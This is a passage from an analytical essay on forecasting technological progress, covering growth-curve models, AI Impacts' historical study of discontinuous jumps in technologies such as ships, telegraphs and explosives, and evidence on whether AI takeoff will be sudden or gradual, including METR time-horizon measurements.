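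Coal output kept growing for much of the next century, so Adams was right about the direction for a long time. His vertical line, like von Foerster's infinite population, was a property of the curve he used. Such dates also tend to move later, because each decade of ordinary growth delays them. The hyperbolic curve that Hanson fitted for comparison reached infinity in 2004. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, his median date was 2031, or 2022 with a different set of historical estimates. With data up to 2019, it became 2047.

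The opposite mistake is to see a ceiling too soon. An S-curve starts out like exponential growth and levels off as it approaches a limit K:

growth rate = r × (1 − y ÷ K)

If r is 40 per cent a year, something at 1 per cent of its limit grows by 39.6 per cent a year. Real records are too noisy to distinguish that from 40 per cent. The early part of the curve therefore gives almost no information about where the limit is, and a forecaster who needs one has to get it from another source.

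Theodore Modis, who has probably fitted more S-curves than anyone, fitted one to internet use in 2005 and expected use to level off at around 72 per cent. In the United States it is now about 92 per cent and still rising. Modis had called his figure notional and warned that later data could change the curve. Internet use was also fairly easy to forecast, because the share of people online can't exceed 100 per cent, while nobody knows of any such limit for technology in general.

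The inventor Ray Kurzweil agrees with Modis that single technologies follow S-curves. But he argues that a successor with a steeper curve replaces each one, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, so overall progress stays exponential. Modis replies that the whole sequence may be the middle of one larger S-curve. Kurzweil says they disagree only about how long progress will take to level off, but that is a large disagreement. An exponential forecast will be nearly right for decades if the limit is a thousand times today's level, but it is already wrong if the limit is only twice today's level.

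Fitting the past more closely can't settle the question, because both curves already fit it. Fisher and Severini think the answer depends more on beliefs about history than on technical knowledge. That seems right for a forecast about all technology over a century. For a single technology, an engineer may well know of a physical limit, and knowing it is more useful than fitting more curves.

### Technologies invented since

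Suppose a forecaster wants to know how long a machine that goes on sale next year will take to spread through the world economy. If history consists of growth modes, she should look mainly at inventions from the industrial mode, and she can treat the electric motor of the 1880s and the computer of the 1950s as equally good cases. She might reasonably leave out the medieval windmill, which spread through an economy that took centuries to double. An invention's date is useful here only as a sign of how quickly the surrounding economy could pay for new machines and learn to use them.

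If growth is hyperbolic, the Industrial Revolution was part of a longer acceleration. The windmill, the motor and the computer then belong to one series, and anyone comparing them has to adjust each for the pace of its time. A machine that took 60 years to spread when the economy doubled every 30 years took two doublings. If machines spread in step with the economy, the same process would take 40 years at today's pace of about 20 years per doubling. Christiano recommends counting history in doublings in much this way, which gives the years from 2000 to 2019 as much weight as nine centuries of Hanson's farming mode.

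The models also differ on how much one invention can matter. *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (AI Impacts, 2020) points out that if the Industrial Revolution was a wild departure from the trend, specific new technologies were probably responsible, and others might do the same again. If it was on trend, no particular machine mattered as much, because without James Watt's steam engine, growth in a world with that many people and that much capital would probably have sped up through something else. AI Impacts has no considered view on which is right, but in its very crude plot of how long the economy took to double against its size, the Industrial Revolution is almost exactly on trend.

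Someone who thinks growth comes in distinct modes therefore has more reason to ask whether a new machine is different in kind. Most inventions within a mode help keep growth at its usual rate, and it takes something unusual to start the next mode. The new mode's early progress might also be easy to miss, as with the fast sector that was still only 3 per cent of the economy after 75 years.

Neither model gives much support to the expectation that growth will stay as it is because it has been steady for so long. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* argues that a history of separate modes allows for another, faster one, just as a smooth acceleration allows for further acceleration. Garfinkel doubts the smooth curve but still thinks that two past jumps make another more likely than not.

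Estimates of when the next transition will come vary widely, which is about what we should expect with only two earlier transitions to go on, one of them in prehistory. Erdil counted about ten doublings of world output in the two centuries of the industrial mode, and from the lengths of the earlier modes he put the chance of its ending at around 10 per cent for each further doubling. That makes the chance about even after seven more doublings, or some 140 years at the present pace, before he takes account of any particular technology such as AI. Hanson, starting from much the same history, expected the change within a century, and Roodman's median is 21 years away.

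## How often has a technology leapt ahead of its trend?

The growth models differ on how much a single invention can matter, and one world economy doesn't provide enough evidence to settle the question. There are many more records for particular technologies, such as the tallest building or the fastest ocean crossing, so a forecaster can count how often one of them jumped. The main attempt to do this is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers kept extending until 2020. AI Impacts studies how AI might develop, and its researchers wanted to know whether AI was likely to improve suddenly.

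### How to turn a jump into years

The researchers started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have leapt ahead of their trends. They asked people on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes (AI Impacts, *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*), and offered $50 to $500 for strong examples (Discover, *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*). For each suggestion they looked for a measure with historical data, such as the pounds of cotton one worker could clean of seeds in a day. They left out measures far from anything people care about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

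Next they calculated a past rate of progress for each new record. This was usually the average rate between the previous record and an earlier one, chosen so that progress between the two roughly followed a single straight line or exponential curve. If a record hardly moved until 1967 and then climbed steeply, they would judge a 1992 machine by the rate since 1967. They generally recognised a faster rate only after two jumps in a row, so that one freak result would not change their expectations.

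The size of a jump is then:

jump in years = (new record − last record) ÷ past rate − years since the last record

In AI Impacts' example, progress had been running at 2 units a year, and the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units. A new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the calculation uses doublings instead of units. If a record has doubled every 20 years and a new machine multiplies it by eight after five years, that is three doublings, or 60 years of progress, so the jump is 55 years.

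Because of the subtraction, late progress doesn't count. If nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, the jump is zero.

Measuring jumps in years makes them look bigger in slow-moving fields. If progress in the example had been 40 units a year, the same machine would have been exactly on trend. A jump of a thousand years may therefore reflect slow earlier progress more than a remarkable new machine.

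AI Impacts counted only jumps of at least ten years and called those of a century or more "large". Many of the trends were noisy or had few data points, so a researcher also judged whether each jump was a clear break with the past and called it "robust" if it was.

### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts investigated 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of more than ten years. Of the 88 such jumps, 39 were large, but only 20 were robust. Because one event can produce jumps in several trends, AI Impacts also counted events. It found 63, ten of which caused a robust jump of more than a century. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes these ten in detail.

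| Event | Measure | Size of jump (years) | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Stone building on a colossal scale |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | A message could cross without a ship |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | Mostly its size |
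| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 | The cable kept working |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 | Mostly its range |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 | Crossing by air in one hop |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 | A much thinner deck |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 | Energy from atomic nuclei |
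| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | A rocket with intercontinental range |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 | Little; a related material came a year earlier |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32 per cent) had at least one large, robust jump. An average trend had about one such jump per thousand years, but these jumps accounted for 14 per cent of total progress.

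These rates are too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. In the same way, someone who asked friends to name houses that might have had a fire, and then worked out what share of them had, would badly overestimate the risk of fire. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The bound is loose partly because the researchers followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it. Grace came to think that large jumps were more common than she had supposed, since many turned up where nobody had been specifically looking. She expected the data to contain many small errors, but would have been surprised if correcting them had added or removed more than three of the ten events.

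### Jumps without a new kind of machine

The *Great Eastern* is an example of a jump that needed little novelty. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built it about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. It had several innovations, including a double hull, but iron steamships were already common. It lost money for years, and its owners sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cables, including the transatlantic cable of 1866.

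The Paris Gun, which German forces used to bombard Paris from 75 miles away, shot shells about 25 miles into the air. The previous record known to AI Impacts was about one mile. The gun carried a small payload and could barely hit anything smaller than a city, but that was enough for the army's goal of frightening Parisians. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time and that nobody had thought it worth building. If so, the jump came from a change in demand rather than in what engineers could do.

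With superconductors, the new kind of material came a year before the large jump. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. Physicists understood the theory of 1957 to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin, and all the earlier record-holders had been metals or similar materials. In 1986 two researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around 30 kelvin, which won them a Nobel Prize. It scored only 26 years, and Grace judged even that not to be robust. The next year YBa2Cu3O7, another ceramic from the same family, reached over 90 kelvin and scored 140 years.

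### New kinds of machine without a jump

The turbojet counts as new in kind when the claim is about how fast people would fly, yet AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years ahead of trend in the airspeed record between 1903 and 1976. A British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, made that 19-year jump in 1956, 17 years after the first jet flight.

Penicillin produced no jump of that size in progress against syphilis deaths in the United States. AI Impacts found that the biggest departure from the trend was a drop in deaths equal to about five years of progress. It came around 1940, two years before there was enough American penicillin to treat ten people. The earlier treatment, arsenic and bismuth, cured more than 90 per cent of patients who finished it. But it was toxic and took about a year, so perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full dose. Penicillin took about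 eight days, and nearly everyone could complete the course.

Penicillin's advantage would therefore show most clearly in the total burden of treatment, but there are no good figures for that. Even by that measure, it had a strong predecessor in Salvarsan, the arsenic drug that doctors called a "magic bullet" in 1910. Salvarsan had replaced mercury, which killed many patients and may not have helped the rest. Syphilis may be the wrong disease for the comparison. Before penicillin, bacterial infection of the heart valves killed almost everyone who caught it, and a record of those deaths might well show a sudden drop.

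One of the two AI trends was in image recognition. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network with a design suited to images, mislabelled 16.4 per cent of the pictures in an annual contest, where every earlier entry had mislabelled at least 25 per cent. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found that this fell short of a ten-year jump. The result is weak because the contest had existed for only two years, which is hardly enough to establish a trend.

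The chess record is much better. A Swedish list rates the best program each year, and from 1984 to 2018 the top rating rose so evenly that a point four years ahead of the trend, in 2008, stands out. Over those 34 years, chess programs went from losing to grandmasters to beating every human player. Overtaking people was a momentous change for chess, but it didn't require a jump in the ratings.

### The measure and the claim

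The atomic bomb was both new in kind and far ahead of its trend, but only on some measures. Over about a thousand years, chemists had raised the energy of explosives per unit of weight from roughly half that of TNT to about twice. The Nagasaki bomb had about 4,500 times the energy of its weight in TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress, or over 3,000 with other reasonable choices of trend.

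Cost figures give no sign that the first atomic bombs were a cheaper way of making explosions, let alone centuries ahead of the cost trend. In 2014 dollars, an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including a share of the development costs. A ton of TNT had cost about $10,400 around 1920. The comparison is rough because it sets the price of a whole weapon against that of the explosive filling alone.

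AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers a plausible reason for the difference. People care a lot about cost, so they search hard for savings and find many small ones, which keeps progress smooth. They search less hard for ways to make explosives lighter, so a sudden jump is more likely. Grace's figures fit this fairly well. The 16 trends about features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. But such features are also easier to measure, so researchers are more likely to notice when they jump.

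Jumps can happen on measures that matter. Nuclear weapons released far more energy per unit of weight than earlier explosives, which let one aircraft destroy a city. That mattered more than cost to anyone planning air defences, though the price of explosives showed nothing unusual through 1945.

### A jump or faster growth?

Sometimes a new kind of machine barely raises a record at first and then makes it climb much faster. A jet-propelled car first beat the land speed record in 1963, but by too little to count as a jump. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, the record had recently been rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year. From the second jet car in 1964 until the end of 1965, it rose by 164 miles per hour a year.

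AI Impacts found no jumps when it fitted one straight line to the land speed record's whole history, but fitting several shorter lines gave four jumps, each equal to 12 to 25 years of progress at the previous rate. The period of fast progress was also brief. The record had reached about 600 miles per hour by the end of 1965, and it took until 1997 to rise another 160. Jet propulsion therefore produced a burst of progress more than a lasting change in the growth rate.

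The printing press is a better example of lasting change. The summary in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* dates its invention to 1492, which is several decades too late. The background section gives about 1439, the historians who supplied the data put printing with movable type in the 1450s, and the World Economic Forum (2024) dates the press to around 1450. The error does not affect the calculations, because the estimates of book production are a century apart and the first one after the press is for 1500.

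The data points are a century apart, so a jump of a century or two ahead of the trend is not very surprising. The method gives a jump of 180 years in 1500, but also jumps of 161 years in 900 and 134 years in 1200, when scribes copied every book by hand. The press had a clearer effect on the growth rate. Western Europe's output of books had been doubling every 104 years, and after the press it doubled every 43 years until the record ends in 1800.

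Jumps often coincide with changes in growth rate. Grace counted 15 trends whose pace changed sharply, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. At most six of the other 23 trends had a jump. The Pyramid of Djoser, for instance, was the first of five record-breaking pyramids that raised the height record from 13 metres to 146.5 in about a century. Grace infers that a jump may be a warning of more fast progress to come, though she calls this a quick observation that somebody should check.

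Part of the link between jumps and faster growth comes from AI Impacts' method. When a record starts to climb much faster, the method still compares the first new points with the old, slow pace, so those points can easily register as jumps. This probably accounts for some of the second telegraph cable's 1,335-year jump. The 14 cases are therefore weaker evidence for the link than they look, though a forecaster who sees a jump still has good reason to consider faster growth.

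The pyramids are also a warning against expecting fast growth to last. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

### How the curve changes the answer

The number of times a technology has leapt ahead of its trend can depend heavily on the choice of curve, as it does for British warships. *Historic trends in ship size*, by AI Impacts, finds eleven jumps in the tonnage of the largest ships of the line between 1701 and 1867, each 10 to 77 years ahead of the trend, if growth is assumed to be linear at first and exponential later. It finds no jumps of more than ten years if growth is assumed to be hyperbolic. In the hyperbola AI Impacts fitted, the growth rate rises with the cube of tonnage, and ships become infinitely large in about 1869.

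The hyperbola accounts well for the earlier ships. In 1839, 30 years before the hyperbola ends, HMS *Queen* was 41 years ahead of the exponential trend but less than ten years ahead of the hyperbola. She also used no dramatically new technology, so steady acceleration is a reasonable explanation of her size.

The result means much less for the later ships. The iron-hulled HMS *Warrior* of 1860 falls from 77 years ahead to nine, but the formula allows a ship of any size by 1869, so nine was the maximum for a ship launched in 1860. The *Great Eastern* falls from about 400 years to 11, which was also the maximum for 1858. The curve soon failed, because nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019, last revised 2022), an updated version of the study, gives the same headline figures.

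A jump can also come from having too little history to compare with. AI Impacts credits Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, with a jump of 1,465 years in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and the same voyage counts in three different trends. *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* attributes this to reasons other than technology. Crossing times vary a lot, his crew had learned from the first voyage, and he was now heading for a place he knew existed. If sailors had been crossing for centuries, his slow first voyage would never have been a record, and the second might not have been either.

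### Sempere's study

In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere looked for jumps independently and found that the *Great Eastern* was about 40 years ahead in length, because no ship exceeded its length until 1899. AI Impacts' figure was 400 years, partly because it measured tonnage instead of length. AI Impacts also calculated how long shipbuilders would have needed at their pre-1858 pace, whereas Sempere counted the years they actually took, and they had sped up in the meantime. His figure is closer to the ordinary meaning of "years early", but nobody could have calculated it until a longer ship was built.

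He also studied the fastest journeys around the world. He measured each jump against a trend in which the record falls by the same number of days each year, and against one in which it falls by the same percentage each year, so that every halving of the time counts equally.

| Year | How people set the record | Jump if the time falls by equal amounts (years) | Jump if the time falls by equal percentages (years) |
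|---|---|---|---|
| 1586 | A voyage after the first explorers' | 203 | 240 |
| 1870 | Liners and trains | 740 | 1,986 |
| 1931 | Aeroplane | 11 | 40.5 |
| 1961 | Yuri Gagarin's spacecraft | 1 | 27.5 |

On the first scale, the first human spaceflight was barely ahead of the trend. The record time had been falling by about six hours a year, and at that pace it would soon have reached zero. By Sempere's figures, even an instantaneous trip would have been less than two years ahead of the trend. Measuring progress in equal percentages makes more sense here, because a journey time can't fall below zero. Sempere is most confident about the aeroplane, because his data are best between 1870 and 1961.

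Sempere knew he had the same selection problem as AI Impacts, since somebody had suggested the *Great Eastern* to him because it was surprising. He thought general lists of sciences and branches of engineering would give a fairer base rate. Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, partly addressed the problem by reading the histories of many technologies and judging each one by hand. He thought that between 4 and 12 of 50 technologies (8 to 24 per cent) had seen a big jump.

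Sempere's sample is better, but his test is vaguer. He recorded a "big" discontinuity for the Wright brothers on the grounds that they were more analytical and capable than any earlier pioneers. But their aeroplane was too slow to raise the speed record, so some of his "big" cases may be new in kind without being jumps ahead of a trend. He also found that some fields have no fixed scale for measuring a jump. In *Techprior database broad vs specific categories*, he noted that cryptography is one of them, because a cipher's strength depends on the skill of the code-breakers of its day.

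A different approach is to study improvements of every size, not just large ones. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) did this for video-game records and tests of AI systems, and concluded that sudden large gains on the AI tests of the time were relatively unlikely but possible.

### Are jumps a modern phenomenon?

Most of the jumps that AI Impacts found came after 1800, but this is weak evidence for a turning point because earlier records are so poor that the researchers often had no trend to compare a new machine with. They measured two apparent jumps of over a thousand years in cotton cleaning, in 1747 and 1788, but suspect that these appear only because data on earlier machines is missing.

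Jumps have not obviously become more frequent since 1800. Of nine events since 1900 that caused robust jumps of any size, seven had happened by 1960. Among the ten largest, only the R-7 missile and the superconductor came after 1945. This doesn't show that technology has become less inventive, because a jump of a hundred years' progress is harder to achieve when the record is already rising quickly. But it gives forecasters little reason to expect a jump just because a machine is recent.

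### Which jumps could people have foreseen?

A threshold that keeps a fast-improving technology out of the record for a while is a better clue to a leap than the date is. Grace gives the example of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. If the Wright brothers' aeroplane could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners. But aeroplanes didn't have the necessary range, about 1,600 miles, until 1919. By then, sixteen years of improvement had made them about four times as fast as the best liners, and all of that progress entered the record at once.

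A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can only cross an ocean if it starts fast. Grace calculates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing takes about 7,000 knots, while the fastest aeroplanes to have crossed by 1957 flew at about 300. Somebody who tracked only Atlantic crossings would have had no warning of the leap, but anybody who also tracked rockets could have predicted it, because rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes and would break the record once they had the range.

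Other jumps would have been much harder to predict. The theory of superconductors seemed to rule out the discoveries of 1986 and 1987, and few physicists thought an atomic bomb was possible until a few years before they built one. How surprising a jump is also depends on what the observer has already seen. British shipbuilders saw warships grow over many decades, but most people in Japan had seen none of the intermediate steps when American steam warships arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, in 1853.

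## What would a sudden AI takeoff show, and what has happened so far?

People who forecast a sudden AI takeoff seldom rely on how often past technologies improved suddenly. They argue that AI would have a feature no ship or bridge had, because a good enough system could help design a better one. They infer from this feature how fast AI will improve, and they could be right about the feature but wrong about the speed.

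### The intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided they could keep it under control.

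Much of this follows from the definition, since a machine that is better than people at everything is also better at designing machines. But the explosion also requires that machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, then after fifty generations the latest is more than a hundred times as good as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the machines never become more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

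Later writers added reasons to expect that people would build such machines. Fisher and Severini describe how the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that competition would drive people to build them, because the first to succeed would have such a large advantage. Competition makes the attempt more likely, but it doesn't affect whether the gains would shrink.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of advanced AI, argued for a jump in a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed the growth modes. He expected a single project's AI to become far more capable than everyone else's within weeks or even hours.

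Yudkowsky's main reason was that an AI that redesigned itself would improve the thing that makes the improvements. Evolution gave people their brains, and people used them to produce science, but the science had never given them better brains. He compared the change to the first nuclear reactor, in 1942. When each splitting atom caused an average of slightly less than one other to split, the reaction died out. When the average reached 1.0006, the reactor's power doubled about every two minutes.

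He also pointed to human evolution. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, yet only people have reached the Moon. If a modest change to a brain could make that much difference, a modest change to a program might too.

### The case for a gradual takeoff

Hanson's own figures allow for a world economy that doubles every few weeks, but he doubted that one project could grow that fast alone. He thought that a capable mind needs many useful parts, and that most progress comes from small innovations by different people, who sell them, copy them or let them leak, so a single team would struggle to get far ahead. The histories of farming and industry give his view some support, because both sped up growth enormously without any one village or factory outgrowing the rest of the world.

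Paul Christiano, who defended the smooth growth curve against Garfinkel, answered the argument about chimpanzees in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so large gains were available once that ability began to matter. AI companies, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems more useful, so they should already have found most of the easy gains.

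Christiano also gave a testable definition of a gradual takeoff, in which world output completes a doubling over four years before a one-year doubling begins. A four-year doubling requires average growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with the recent 3 or 4 per cent. For example, output would double in four years if it grew by 10, 15, 22 and 30 per cent in successive years. If growth then rose to 45, 70 and finally 100 per cent, the takeoff would count as gradual, even though it would hardly feel gradual. If growth instead stayed at 4 per cent until output doubled in a single year, the takeoff would not count as gradual.

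He expects the gradual version because he thinks that before anyone has an AI that can double world output in a year, someone will have a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. People will use it, and growth will rise early.

Yudkowsky doubts that world output is the right thing to watch. Laws, habits and construction times could delay the use of AI in the wider economy while a system in one laboratory became much better at improving itself. The objection is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders with less to check.

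The two men made comparable forecasts about one event, an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance at about 8 per cent and reported that Yudkowsky had said at least 16 per cent. AI systems reached the gold standard in 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, but this is better evidence about the pace of AI in mathematics than about whether a jump will happen.

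*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AI Impacts, 2018) reviews the arguments for a jump. None of them convinced AI Impacts' researchers that a large jump was more likely for AI than for other technologies. They replied to Good that positive feedback loops are common, but very few become fast enough to dominate the world, so a loop alone doesn't make AI an exception.

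That reply still seems right, but the review also took the base rate of large jumps to be extremely low. AI Impacts' own later study found more of them than its researchers had expected. It also found that progress can be held back until a technology crosses a threshold and then come all at once, as when aeroplanes gained enough range to cross the Atlantic. AI research might have such a threshold. Suppose AI does most of a project almost instantly, but people still do steps that used to take a tenth of the total time. The project then goes ten times as fast. If people's share falls to a hundredth, it goes a hundred times as fast. Removing the last few human steps could therefore speed up research more than removing all the others.

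### When feedback speeds up progress

Feedback doesn't always make growth accelerate. Interest on savings earns more interest, but the account still grows by the same percentage each year. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, discusses the general conditions in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* For AI, Davidson and Houlden (2025) reduce the missing premise in Good's argument to a single number, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

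Software here means everything about an AI system except its chips, including its design and training methods. Software doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful work. The number r is how many times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If r is greater than 1, each doubling of effort yields more than one doubling of software, and progress accelerates.

To see why, suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Twice as good software then does twice as much research each month. With r above 1, a doubling of total effort more than doubles the monthly effort, so the next doubling of the total takes less time. In symbols:

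growth rate of software = a × software^(1 − 1/r)

This is the formula for hyperbolic growth again, with B equal to 1 − 1/r. If the first doubling of software takes six months, later ones go as follows:

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 29 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 8 days |

The number r has much the same role here as the critical mass of uranium, but nobody can yet estimate it nearly as well. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, which includes both an explosion and a slowdown. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also conclude that feedback could but may not overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Their uncertainty fits a middle value so close to 1.

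Limited computing power might stop the acceleration even if r is above 1. Testing a new training method means training a model, which occupies chips for hours or weeks. If experiments take up half of a project's time, infinitely fast thinking would only double its speed. If a million AI researchers shared the chips that used to serve a thousand people, they would spend most of their time waiting for chips. They might reduce the wait by running smaller experiments or guessing better which ones to run, but it isn't clear how much that would help.

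*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, adds two feedback loops to the software loop. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, it helps produce more of them. Both would probably be slower than the software loop, because a chip factory takes years to build.

Davidson and Houlden put about a 60 per cent chance on more than three years of progress happening in less than one year once AI has taken over AI research, and about a 20 per cent chance on more than ten years of progress in that time. On AI Impacts' measure, exactly ten years of progress in one year would be a jump of nine years, just short of the threshold for its list. The measure makes jumps look small in a field that already improves as quickly as AI does.

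### What each outcome would be evidence against

A takeoff of either sort could happen whether or not AI is new in kind.

| Outcome | If AI is new in kind | If AI isn't new in kind | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth takeoff | Machines take over the work of invention a few tasks at a time | Researchers get steadily better tools | Yudkowsky's forecast of a jump within weeks |
| Sudden jump | Machines pass a threshold, such as research without any human step | One company spends far more than anyone before on a familiar design | Christiano's gradual takeoff, if world output jumps too |
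| AI does all the research, but progress doesn't speed up | Machines can invent, but ideas become harder to find or chips run short | Hardly possible, since replacing every researcher would itself be new | Good's explosion |

AI could be different in kind even if its takeoff is smooth, since chess programs overtook every human player without a jump in their ratings. A sudden jump wouldn't prove that AI is different in kind either, because the steamship *Great Eastern* jumped ahead of its trend mostly by being big.

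A jump would be good evidence that AI is new in kind if it came from a system that chose its own research questions and answered them without help. The graph alone couldn't show that, so it is better to look at what the system did. A jump that came from spending would leave Hanson's view of innovation mostly intact.

A lasting acceleration would also be a new turning point, but technologies introduced after it would not necessarily be different in kind. For example, a kettle that went on sale the following year would still boil water like any other.

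### How fast has AI improved?

The best-known record of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks that took from seconds to hours, and gave the same tasks to the models. A horizon of one hour means that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person an hour, even if the model finishes in five minutes.

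In March 2025, the best horizon was about one hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. That is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months.

METR estimated in 2025 that horizons had been doubling every seven months. At that pace, 4.75 doublings would have taken about 33 months, so the progress came about 13 months early. Growth was faster, but it was spread over many models and was far smaller than a ten-year jump. Ten years of progress at the estimated pace is about 17 doublings. If they had all come at once, the horizon would have gone from one hour to about 131,000 hours, or some 65 years of full-time work.

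Even the 13 months depend on the choice of baseline. METR said in 2025 that horizons might already have been doubling every three to five months in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* likewise puts the speedup around 2024, with growth rising from about threefold to about tenfold a year.

| Doubling time used as the baseline | Expected time for 4.75 doublings | Actual time of 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 33 months | 13 months early |
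| 5 months | 24 months | 4 months early |
| 4 months | 19 months | 1 month late |
| 3 months | 14 months | 6 months late |

If the faster pace began in 2024, there has been little further acceleration since March 2025, at least among public models. AI Impacts had a similar problem with the land speed record, because whether it showed any jumps depended on when one judged that a faster trend had begun.

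The task sets also changed between the two measurements. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, and it acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that this slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. The November figure comes from another new set. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling times by less than 10 per cent, but that a systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If an error that large affected only the November tasks, the true lead over the seven-month trend would lie between about 5 and 22 months.

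Equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed the easy stretch before March 2025, which probably made the old seven-month pace look faster than it was, so the 13 months may understate the acceleration. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that measures of AI ability, unlike thermometers, don't have units of equal size, so the size of a supposed leap always depends partly on the scale.

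The closest thing to a claimed jump came in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* converted the model's gain on a general index of AI ability into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, from an earlier Claude model's 12 hours to 87 hours. METR later estimated about 16 hours, as Marcus reported in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, which is less than half a doubling. That estimate may be too low, because the model could do most of METR's tasks and few of them were longer. Estimates at that length are also very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives one model's range as 5 to 66 hours. But even eight months of progress in two would be a jump of only about six months.

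Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of such models, also objects that succeeding half the time is a low standard and that the tasks are all about software. The second objection matters more for a takeoff. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. In November, METR tested models on work that is harder to check, and they did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

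### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal index of test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index includes models that Anthropic hasn't released, and thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the steady acceleration appears only when those models are included.

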